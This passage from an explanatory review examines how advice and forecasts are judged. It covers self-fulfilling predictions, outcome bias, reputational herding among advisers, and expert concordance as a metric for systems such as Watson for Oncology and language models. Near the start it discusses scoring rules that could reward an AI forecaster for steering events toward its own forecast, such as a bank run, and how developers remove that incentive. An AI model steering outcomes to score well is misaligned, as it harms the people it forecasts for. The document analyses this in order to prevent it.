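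They prove that every rule with such a guarantee has a similar imbalance, and that with three or more outcomes no rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Even with two outcomes, these rules favour either the highest or the lowest self-consistent forecast. A badly chosen rule could therefore favour the 90% forecast of a bank run.

Boeken and colleagues instead remove the reward for making events predictable. The expected Brier penalty has two parts, *q*(1 − *q*) for unpredictability and (*r* − *q*)² for inaccuracy, and they charge only for the second. A single outcome isn't enough to separate the two parts. If the same forecast applies to *n* similar cases and the event happens in a share *m* of them, an estimate that is right on average is

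(*r* − *m*)² − *m*(1 − *m*)/(*n* − 1).

In the drift example, the average penalty is zero for an honest report and about 0.003 for a report of 0.233. An agency that issues one forecast for 50 similar towns could use this method, but a pollster forecasting a single election could not. The method also treats the three self-consistent forecasts of a bank run as equally good.

Chan proposes paying experts a fixed fee and fining them if an audit finds that they misreported. Honesty is then the best strategy, as long as the chance of getting caught rises with the size of the lie. But auditors may find a false forecast as plausible as a true one, and Chan notes that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm. A fixed fee also gives experts no reason to do careful research.

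AI developers can also repeatedly adjust a system's forecast to match the outcomes of its previous forecast, without rewarding it for changing those outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, this leads to a self-consistent forecast. The system has no incentive to steer outcomes, but its first forecast can determine where it ends up. In the bank example, a forecast that starts below 60% falls towards 10%, and one that starts above 60% rises towards 90%.

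### How can anyone tell whether a prediction has an effect?

The most direct test is to assign predictions at random and compare the outcomes. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, develop this into a procedure for yes-or-no predictions that an organisation can run before it trains or deploys a model. If the event happens in a share *a* of cases after one prediction and *b* after the other, they estimate that each group needs

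3.84 × [2(*a* + *b*) − (*a* + *b*)²] / [2(*a* − *b*)²]

cases for a test at the 5% level.

In the drift example, announcing 20% leads to a chance of 28%, and announcing 40% leads to a chance of 32%. The formula gives about 1,010 cases per group, which is enough to detect the difference only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about twice as many cases.

A hospital can't ethically tell doctors that randomly chosen patients are dying. Randomizing predictions can also miss an effect that helps some people and harms others equally, so finding no difference doesn't prove that predictions have no influence. And if a random prediction changes both the decision maker's action and other people's behaviour, the result combines the two effects. Measuring only the effect through other people's behaviour requires keeping the action the same in both groups.

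Gower-Winter and Krempl knew of no data set designed for studying these effects, so they used records from ZOZOTOWN, a fashion website that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position appeared to affect clicks on men's items (*p* = 0.014) but not on women's (*p* = 0.87). Even for men's items, the correlation was only 0.004, and they detected the effect in only 52% of random samples of 100,000 records. This is weak evidence about forecasts, because an item's position isn't a statement about what the customer will do.

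*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) cites studies of how predictions change outcomes in lending, house sales and education. In the best-known school experiment, published in 1968, Rosenthal and Jacobson told teachers that certain pupils were about to make rapid progress, though they had picked those pupils at random. Over the following year, the pupils' IQ scores rose by about four points more than their classmates', mostly because of large gains in the first two grades. Critics have questioned how reliable the tests were for such young children.

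Past records can sometimes replace an experiment, but they lack overlap if a model always makes the same prediction for the same kind of person. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that a prediction's effect on the outcome can be estimated if the predictions included some randomness or, under certain conditions, if the model sorted people into a few categories. With categories, an analyst can compare people just above and just below a threshold, as in the Mercari coupon study. These comparisons are possible only if the organisation stored each prediction along with the outcome.

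## Does being judged by outcomes make advisers cautious or conformist?

Clients usually judge an adviser by how the chosen action turned out, because they have little other evidence. An adviser who expects this may change their advice to protect their reputation. The advice may become more cautious, more conventional or bolder, depending on what clients can see and what advisers know about their own ability.

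### Outcome bias

Outcome bias is the tendency to think worse of a decision because it turned out badly, even when the decision maker could not have known better. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested for it in five experiments. In the first, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician performs a bypass operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all matched pairs of cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points.

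Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but their own ratings still showed the bias.

Outcomes can still bias how people judge a decision when they know what the rejected option would have brought. In the third experiment, a man takes a certain $200 instead of an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. A client who could see what the rejected option would have brought could calculate regret, but might still mistake luck for judgement.

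In the fifth experiment, another student draws a card from a deck with an unknown mix of colours and then switches to an ordinary deck. Red cards pay $20. Switching is sensible after a black card but not after a red one, because a red card suggests that the unknown deck contains more red cards. Participants still preferred the lucky decision maker. After the student won twice, 13 participants became more willing to let the student decide for them and one became less willing. After the student lost twice, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

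Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one outcome. On average, they rated the decision 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Even among the 44 people who said that outcomes shouldn't count, the ratings were 1.71 and 0.96. People rated physicians' and patients' decisions about equally when the operation succeeded, but after a failure they gave physicians 0.45 and patients 0.90. Advisers may therefore have more to fear from a bad result than people who decide for themselves. The bias may not extend to every kind of judgement, since *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* failed to reproduce a similar effect on how ethical people consider a decision.

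Judging by outcomes is not always a mistake. A client who doesn't know what the adviser knew can reasonably treat a failure as some evidence of bad advice. But a client who only asks whether a venture succeeded gives advisers a reason to be too cautious. Suppose one market has a 90% chance of earning $1 million and another has a 50% chance of earning $4 million, and both otherwise earn nothing. The second is worth more than twice as much on average, but an adviser who fears failure will recommend the first. (One paid a share of the profit would not, unless they disliked risk.)

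### Why it is safer to be wrong in company

Reputation can distort advice even when clients are unbiased and draw the correct conclusions from what they see. Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) showed that managers may ignore their own information and copy each other because they care about how the labour market rates them.

Suppose half of all consultants are able, meaning that their research on a market is right 80% of the time. The other consultants' research is right half the time. Nobody, including the consultants, knows who is able. Able consultants pick up the same evidence, so they always reach the same conclusion, right or wrong. The others make unrelated errors.

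Carla has advised one firm to enter Poland, and its results will show everyone whether the Polish market is good. Dan now advises a second firm. Poland was equally likely to be good or bad before anyone did any research, and Dan's research says it is bad. If clients believe that Dan reports his findings honestly, they will put these chances on his being able:

| Dan's advice | Poland proves good | Poland proves bad |
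|---|---|---|
| Enter, like Carla | 65% | 46% |
| Stay out | 13% | 53% |

If Dan is wrong along with Carla, he keeps most of his reputation, because able consultants sometimes make the same mistake. If he is wrong alone, he loses most of it. Carla's research and his own cancel out, so he thinks Poland is equally likely to be good or bad. His expected reputation is about 56% if he agrees with her and 33% if he honestly disagrees. If clients realise that he would agree whatever he found, they learn nothing from his advice and his reputation stays at 50%, which is still better than 33%.

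Scharfstein and Stein thought that this required able advisers to make the same errors. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that it usually doesn't. Suppose able consultants' errors are unrelated. Dan's reputation will then be 62% if he is right and 29% if he is wrong, whatever Carla said. He has no reason to copy her if Poland is equally likely to be good or bad. But if Poland had a 60% chance of being good before the research, he expects a reputation of 48% from recommending it and 42% from advising against it. He therefore recommends entering even if a good Polish market would earn the firm $2 million and a bad one would lose it $4 million, an average loss of $0.4 million.

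### When dissent pays

The incentive can reverse if advisers know something about their own ability. Suppose Dan has done excellent work that clients haven't seen. Disagreeing with Carla is risky for a weak consultant, so Dan can show confidence in his ability by doing it. In the example where able consultants make the same errors, Ottaviani and Sørensen's formula implies that Dan will copy Carla if he privately puts his chance of being able below two-thirds, but not if higher. If able consultants' errors are unrelated, the threshold falls to about 55%.

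The advice is still inefficient, because some consultants with no special ability will also contradict Carla to look confident, which economists call anti-herding.

Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, found that the same manager can overreact to new information early in a career and underreact to it later. Their manager wants to look like a fast learner. Suppose everyone expects a project to earn $4 million and the manager finds evidence pointing to $6 million. A manager with excellent information might raise the estimate to $5.5 million, and one with poor information only to $4.5 million. A manager with poor information therefore exaggerates the change to look better informed. Later, when new evidence contradicts the estimate, changing it would suggest that the original information was bad, so the manager keeps the estimate.

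### What forecasters do to look good

*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) compares three aims a forecaster might have. Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2%, and a forecaster has equally precise private evidence that points to 4%.

| Forecaster's aim | Weight on private evidence | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 3.0% |
| Looking well informed to trusting readers | 25% | 2.5% |
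| Winning a contest against many others | 62% | 3.2% |

If the forecaster honestly predicts 3%, trusting readers will infer that the private evidence pointed to 4%. The forecaster expects growth of 3%, and so expects that evidence to look wrong. Predicting 2.5% instead makes these readers think the evidence pointed to 3%, which matches the growth the forecaster expects. If readers see through this, the forecaster can no longer convey precise information. In the simplest case, readers learn only whether the private evidence was above or below 2%.

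A contest has the opposite effect. Honest forecasts cluster around the shared expectation, so a winner with a forecast close to 2% shares the prize with many others. A more extreme forecast is less likely to be right but has fewer rivals. Ottaviani and Sørensen mention the Wall Street Journal's forecasting survey, where the most accurate forecaster typically gets a write-up.

### Can clients see too much?

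Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, distinguishes between observing an expert's action and observing its outcome. Observing the action can encourage experts to do whatever people expect an able expert to do.

Suppose exactly one of two markets, Poland or Spain, would be profitable, and in 70% of cases it is Poland. Half of all consultants are able and always find the right market. The rest do research that is no better than a coin toss, and again nobody knows which consultants are able. Able consultants recommend Poland 70% of the time and the others 50%. A board that sees only the advice will therefore put the chance that a consultant is able at 58% after a recommendation of Poland and 38% after a recommendation of Spain.

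A consultant whose research favours Spain would therefore do better to recommend Poland, even though Spain is the right choice in 56% of such cases. If every consultant does this, the firm picks the right market 70% of the time instead of 75%, and the board learns nothing about which consultants are able. Both harms also occur in Prat's model.

The temptation disappears if the board judges consultants after it knows the result. A consultant whose research favours Spain then expects a reputation of 38% from saying so and 29% from recommending Poland, whether the board sees only the result or the advice as well. Prat finds more generally that information about actions and about consequences can complement each other. A board could therefore keep advice confidential until the results are in. The results of strategic decisions could take a decade, though, and until then the board can judge advisers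 only by how sensible their advice sounds.

Letting evaluators see the consequences of an expert's choice can also do harm. Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that it can make experts more likely to choose the action that is probably right, which is bad if one kind of error does far more damage than the other. For example, an engineer who wants to be proved right will call a dam safe if it has a 10% chance of failing, even if the town below should evacuate.

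### Is agreement a sign of herding?

Advisers also agree for honest reasons. Most of them read the same reports, and it can be sensible to learn from each other. Suppose each consultant's research is right 70% of the time, and the first two recommend Poland based on their own findings. A third, whose research favours Spain, has two findings against one and should honestly recommend Poland. Every later consultant should do the same if they know only their own findings and the earlier advice. A hundred consultants may then agree based on only two pieces of research. Economists call this statistical herding, and it can happen even when advisers don't care about their reputations.

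Honest forecasts vary less than the outcomes they predict, because part of every outcome is unpredictable, so low variation is weak evidence of caution or conformity. Ottaviani and Sørensen recommend checking whether forecasts are related to their own errors. Honest forecasts are unrelated to their errors. If forecasters exaggerate, unusually high forecasts tend to be too high and unusually low ones too low. If they shade their forecasts towards the shared expectation, the pattern is reversed.

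Ottaviani and Sørensen cite work by Zitzewitz and by Bernhardt and colleagues that found a strong pattern of exaggeration. This is evidence against the idea that forecasters generally make similar forecasts to one another, although overconfidence could produce the same pattern as a contest between forecasters.

Career incentives seem to differ by age. In a 2000 study, Hong, Kubik and Solomon found that inexperienced stock analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate earnings forecasts. Among equally accurate analysts, bold forecasts were also riskier for the inexperienced, and they stayed closer to the consensus. Lamont found that economists in Business Week's annual survey made more radical and less accurate forecasts as they became older and more established. Chevalier and Ellison found that older mutual fund managers also invested more boldly.

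All three findings go against Prendergast and Stole's prediction that people start out bold and become rigid with experience. They fit the theory that people become bolder as they learn how good they are, or as they have less to lose. The job losses are the best evidence of pressure to conform. The behaviour itself is more ambiguous, because an honest novice with weak private evidence would also stay close to the consensus. If the private evidence in the growth example were only a quarter as precise as the shared expectation, the honest forecast would be 2.4% instead of 3%.

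American football provides a clearer test of whether the conventional choice is worse, because teams face similar choices thousands of times. A team has four attempts to advance ten yards, and on the fourth it usually kicks the ball instead of risking a failed attempt. In a 2006 paper, the economist David Romer used first-quarter plays from three professional seasons to estimate the value of each choice. When the estimates favoured trying to advance, teams still kicked about nine times out of ten.

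In one of Romer's examples, a team is two yards from the goal line early in the game. A kick is almost certain to earn three points. Trying for a touchdown earns seven points about three times in seven, which is also three points on average. But a failed attempt leaves the opponents with the ball near their own goal line, so trying for the touchdown is better overall. A coach may still prefer to kick, because fans will blame him for a failed gamble but not for a routine kick.

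Romer's results show that the usual choice was worse, but not why coaches made it. They may simply have misjudged the odds. Professional teams have since become much more willing to go for it on fourth down. That could be because coaches learned the odds, or because published calculations gave them a way to defend a gamble that failed.

### Do the remedies work?

Clients can reduce outcome bias by judging the adviser's reasoning instead of the result. Before the decision, the adviser records the options considered, the probabilities and the main evidence. Reviewers then grade this record without knowing what happened. Warning reviewers about the bias is not enough, since people show it even when they believe outcomes shouldn't affect their judgment. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and colleagues in which drawing attention to decision makers' intentions before the evaluation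 reduced the bias.

However, a written record can encourage the conformism in Prat's model, because it shows reviewers the adviser's action before the consequences are known. It may also make an adviser reluctant to change course, like the managers in Prendergast and Stole's model. One precaution is to state in the record what evidence would change the advice, so that a later change follows the plan instead of looking like an admission of error.

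Judging an adviser on many decisions together reduces the role of luck. An adviser whose recommendations succeed 60% of the time has a 40% chance of failing on any one of them, but only about a 15% chance of failing on most of 25 independent ones. This makes it safer for the adviser to recommend a good gamble. Pooling decisions helps much less if all 25 outcomes depend on the same economy, and advisers on rare decisions may never make enough recommendations to be judged this way.

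Paying advisers for results relative to a benchmark removes luck that everyone shares, such as a recession, but it can make conformity more attractive. Suppose most of a firm's rivals enter Spain, which earns $8 million in a strong economy and $2 million in a weak one. Poland is equally likely to earn $4 million more than Spain or $2 million less, so it earns $1 million more on average. An adviser judged by the firm's profit faces risk in both markets, but one judged against the rivals faces none in Spain, because the firm's result will match theirs. If that adviser would lose the contract for falling behind, they will recommend Spain. A large prize for beating every rival would instead encourage extreme advice, as in a forecasting contest.

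Ottaviani and Sørensen show that clients can restore honest forecasting by committing to judge forecasters only by the size of their errors. Clients must then ignore anything else a forecast reveals about ability, which is hard when they are deciding whom to hire next. The commitment also doesn't work for recommendations that determine which outcome the client sees.

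## Is agreement with experts a good substitute for outcomes?

Evaluators who can't observe outcomes, or can't wait for them, often measure concordance, the share of cases in which an adviser recommends what human experts chose. A hospital can calculate an AI system's concordance from last year's files, without following any patients. It can score every case, because the files record what the experts chose even if nobody knows how the rejected treatments would have worked. But the experts' mistakes count as correct answers.

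### What does concordance measure?

Suppose each case has two options, one of them better. The adviser picks the better one with probability *q* and the expert with probability *e*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the concordance is

*qe* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *e*) = (1 − *e*) + (2*e* − 1)*q*.

For an expert who is right 80% of the time, this gives the first three rows below. The last row shows an adviser who makes the same errors as the expert.

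| Adviser | Right | Concordance |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 50% | 50% |
| Equals the expert, with independent errors | 80% | 68% |
| Is always right | 100% | 80% |
| Copies the expert | 80% | 100% |

If advisers' errors are independent of the expert's, concordance ranks advisers correctly as long as the expert is right more than half the time. It also shrinks the differences between them. If the expert were right only 55% of the time, a perfect adviser would agree with the expert 55% of the time and a guesser 50%.

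Shared errors can reverse the ranking. If the adviser and the expert are both wrong in a share *s* of cases, the concordance is

*q* + *e* − 1 + 2*s*,

so at a given accuracy, each percentage point of shared error adds two points. An adviser who is right 80% of the time and shares half of the expert's mistakes scores 80%, the same as a perfect adviser. Now suppose a developer starts with a copy of the expert and corrects a quarter of the expert's mistakes. Accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, but concordance falls from 100% to 95%. A developer who tuned the system for concordance would undo the improvement.

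Errors that a model shares with experts are hard to recognise without outcomes. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* compared a language model with a tumour board, a group of specialists who decide on treatment together. Across 30 cases, the model was more likely to depart from the guidelines when the board did too. The study attributes this to the cases being complex and leaving room for judgement, but the same pattern would appear if the model and the board had made the same mistake.

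The adviser's accuracy can differ from the expert's by at most the share of cases where they disagree, because they are equally accurate in the cases where they agree. If they agree in 95% of cases and the expert is right in 80%, the adviser is right in 75% to 85%. But evaluators seldom know how often the expert is right.

A panel can be a better standard than one expert. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But if they all learned the same mistaken rule, the majority will repeat the mistake.

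### Watson for Oncology

IBM developed Watson for Oncology with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. The system sorted cancer treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) compared the system's recommendations with those of a hospital tumour board in Bengaluru for 638 breast cancers and reported 93% concordance.

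Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, showed how much that figure depended on the method of counting:

| What counted as agreement | Concordance |
|---|---|
| The board's original choice was "recommended" | 46% |
| It was "recommended" or "for consideration" | 73% |
| The same, after the board reconsidered the disagreements | 93% |

The board reviewed cases a second time because treatments had changed since its original decisions, and this review was blinded. But it reconsidered only the cases where it had disagreed with Watson, so concordance could only rise. If it had also reconsidered the others and moved away from Watson in a tenth of them, the result would have been about 86%. Coiera also objects that the study doesn't report the length of the "for consideration" list, which matters because a long enough list would match almost any choice.

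Results elsewhere varied widely. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies and found concordance of 81.5%, or 52.7% if only "recommended" treatments counted. For advanced stomach cancer it was 42%, based on 43 patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reports 91% for 250 patients in Shanghai. A Chinese breast cancer study listed in *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* found 69%, with only 25% "recommended". These figures don't show whether patients would have lived longer on Watson's advice.

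Internal IBM documents were later much less favorable to Watson. According to STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018), one or two doctors per cancer type had trained the system on invented patients, so its advice reflected those doctors' preferences. Andrew Norden, an IBM executive and co-author of the 638-case study, had presented the documents to colleagues in 2017. One document describes the concordance studies as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely".

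IBM disputed the report (Morris, 2018) and told STAT that it had released 11 software updates in the past year. The documents don't mention any harm to patients.

Concordance doesn't account for how harmful a disagreement is. In one of the documents' examples, Watson recommended chemotherapy plus bevacizumab for a man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although bevacizumab carries a warning about fatal haemorrhage. Memorial Sloan Kettering believed this was a system test and not a real patient. Concordance would count the recommendation as one disagreement, the same as if Watson and the experts had chosen different but equally good drugs, so a system could make this mistake in 1% of cases and still score 99%.

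If Watson had learned a few doctors' preferences, concordance would partly measure how closely other doctors resembled them. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* offers only a hint of this, because it compared just three American breast cancer experts and the p-value was 0.1. The expert who had worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering chose Watson's "recommended" option most often, 84% of the time compared with 75%.

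### Language models and tumour boards

Recent studies of language models have repeated the Watson design. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* found that the models agreed with a tumour board about 60% to 70% of the time on cancers of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts. The board had chosen chemotherapy in 77 of the 107 cases, so a rule that recommended chemotherapy to everybody would have matched the board's type of treatment 72% of the time.

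Which model looks better can also depend on how agreement is defined. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* tested two small models on 17 patients. Gemma-3-12b agreed with the board on whether treatment should aim at a cure in 16 cases, and gpt-oss-20b agreed in 10. But gemma-3-12b agreed on which treatment to give first in only 6 cases, and gpt-oss-20b in 7.

The board in this study decided before it saw the models' advice, which is useful because experts who see the advice first may follow it, as judges in Dane County sometimes did. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that lenient recommendations made bail judges 30% to 40% more likely to decide leniently in marginal cases. Suppose an expert would agree with an adviser 68% of the time but, after seeing the advice, switches to the adviser's choice in a quarter of the disagreements.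 Concordance rises to 76% even though the advice is no better.

The head and neck board recorded its own decisions, then read the models' advice and could change its mind. It did so once, to add a follow-up examination that nobody had carried out. That case is better evidence of usefulness than any of the concordance figures, because an adviser who always agrees can't improve a decision. A Dutch company working with Watson told STAT that it cared less about concordance than "whether the system will challenge us in our thinking".

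Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma*, examined survival as well as agreement. They gave the records of 13,614 Korean liver cancer patients to three models from 2024 and early 2025. The models' advice matched the treatment patients had received only 27% to 33% of the time. They also compared the survival of patients whose treatment matched a model's advice with that of the rest. After adjustment for recorded differences, patients whose treatment matched ChatGPT 4o's advice had a 26% lower death rate than the rest in early-stage cancer, but a 65% higher one in advanced cancer.

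Yang and colleagues attribute this pattern to differences between patients, so it doesn't show that the models' advice was good for the first group and deadly for the second. In early-stage disease, the models often recommended surgery, but doctors tended to choose something gentler for patients with weak livers, so the patients whose treatment matched the recommendation were healthier to begin with. In advanced disease, the cancer had spread beyond the liver in 62% of the matched patients and 24% of the others. Weighting the records to balance such differences didn't remove the pattern, but the registry had no scans, so the weighting could not account for whether a surgeon could have removed the tumour. The AI Clinician's apparent success could also have come from differences between patients.

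### Can experts tell which research will succeed?

Expert judgement is also the usual standard for research proposals, since most proposals are never carried out. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked ten AI safety researchers to score proposals written by a language model. They used the scores to form 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers clearly preferred one, and asked other models to pick it. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing.

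The 77% is itself a measure of agreement. If every pair had a right answer and the researchers were equally good, with independent errors, each would be right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would agree with them 87% of the time, and the model's 60% agreement would correspond to an accuracy of about 64%. If the researchers shared mistaken ideas about what works, these accuracy figures could be too high.

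Agreement was also much lower before Baig and colleagues selected the cases. Researchers who scored proposals alone agreed on 53% of pairs, little better than chance. When researchers discussed the proposals in twos and only confident judgements were kept, agreement rose to 68%. The final benchmark excluded close calls by keeping only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five.

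Transcripts of the discussions show why the researchers differed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. In 23% they expected different experimental results, which only the experiment could settle. In another 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, so there may have been no right answer.

A few studies have checked expert judgement against results. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, some written by experts and some by a language model. Expert reviewers scored the ideas beforehand and the finished projects afterwards, without knowing each idea's source. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the effectiveness scores fell from 6.00 to 4.13 for the AI ideas and from 4.83 to 4.78 for the human ideas. The AI ideas lost their clear early lead, and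 the final difference was not significant.

Blinding reviewers removes prejudice for or against AI, but it can't give them knowledge they lack. Here, a blinded panel favoured ideas that turned out no better than the others.

Models may predict some results better than experts. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) used pairs of published ideas and asked which had performed better on benchmarks. A system built on GPT-4.1 was right 64.4% of the time on language-processing ideas and beat a group of human experts by a large margin. If the experts' judgments had been the answer key, the system would have been marked wrong whenever it correctly disagreed with them. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) offers 11,488 more pairs labelled by results. Such data cover only ideas that somebody tested and reported,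 so they are less informative about ideas that researchers turn down.

In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) avoided this gap by having a program attempt all 415 experiments that six models proposed, including those the models ranked last. The models' first choices matched the experiment that three AI auditors valued most more often than a random pick would. Kanke could not show that these choices did better than taking the first experiment on the list. The auditors' valuations are still judgements, but they made them after seeing the results of both the favoured and the rejected experiments.

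*IdeaTaste* (2026) instead scores models by how closely their proposals match what researchers published the following year. This would penalise a brilliant idea that everybody else had missed. However, experts who reviewed proposals blind gave the lowest ratings to those that resembled no human paper. This supports the benchmark, though the experts were again judging expected success.

A panel that reviews advice after the outcome is known has more facts, but for most decisions it learns only how the chosen option turned out. Outcome bias then makes a lucky recommendation look wise. If the panel grades the advice both before and after learning the result, it can at least see how much the result changed its opinion.

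### Learning from the disagreements

Any difference in value between the adviser and the expert comes from the cases where they disagree, and concordance only counts those cases.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied whether judges or an algorithm were right when they disagreed about bail. They used 37,855 decisions by 62 judges in a large American city, where the algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant. The judges overrode it 18% of the time, so their concordance with it was 82%.

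Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that strictness alone couldn't make a judge look accurate. They asked how many defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had released the same number as the judge, starting with those with the lowest risk scores. Some of those people had stayed in jail, so their outcomes were missing.

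The near-random assignment of judges helped to estimate the missing outcomes. Suppose that, among defendants below some risk score, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 14% of the people they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 16%. Extending this trend to a 100% release rate gives 18%, the estimated misconduct rate if the algorithm released everyone below that score. Without this extrapolation, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

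Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They also estimate that nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random, and that the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average. These estimates depend on the extrapolation and on the assumption that judges care only about preventing misconduct, but the results were similar under several alternatives.

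The skilled and unskilled judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants, so concordance could not have distinguished the two groups. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the unskilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

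An evaluator can save effort by concentrating on disagreements. In the study of American breast cancer experts, seven of the 88 cases produced 59% of the disagreements with Watson, so carefully reviewing those seven would have covered most of them. Where a trial is possible, it can randomise only the cases where the adviser and the expert differ. Suppose they differ in 20% of cases, and in those cases the adviser's choice succeeds 70% of the time and the expert's 60%. As with near-ties, drawing lots in about 710 such cases would be enough to detect the difference, and finding them would take about 3,550 cases in all. A trial that assigned every case to the adviser or the expert would need about 17,800, because most patients would get the same treatment either way. Drawing lots is acceptable only if both choices are defensible, so someone would first have to remove cases like the bleeding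 patient.
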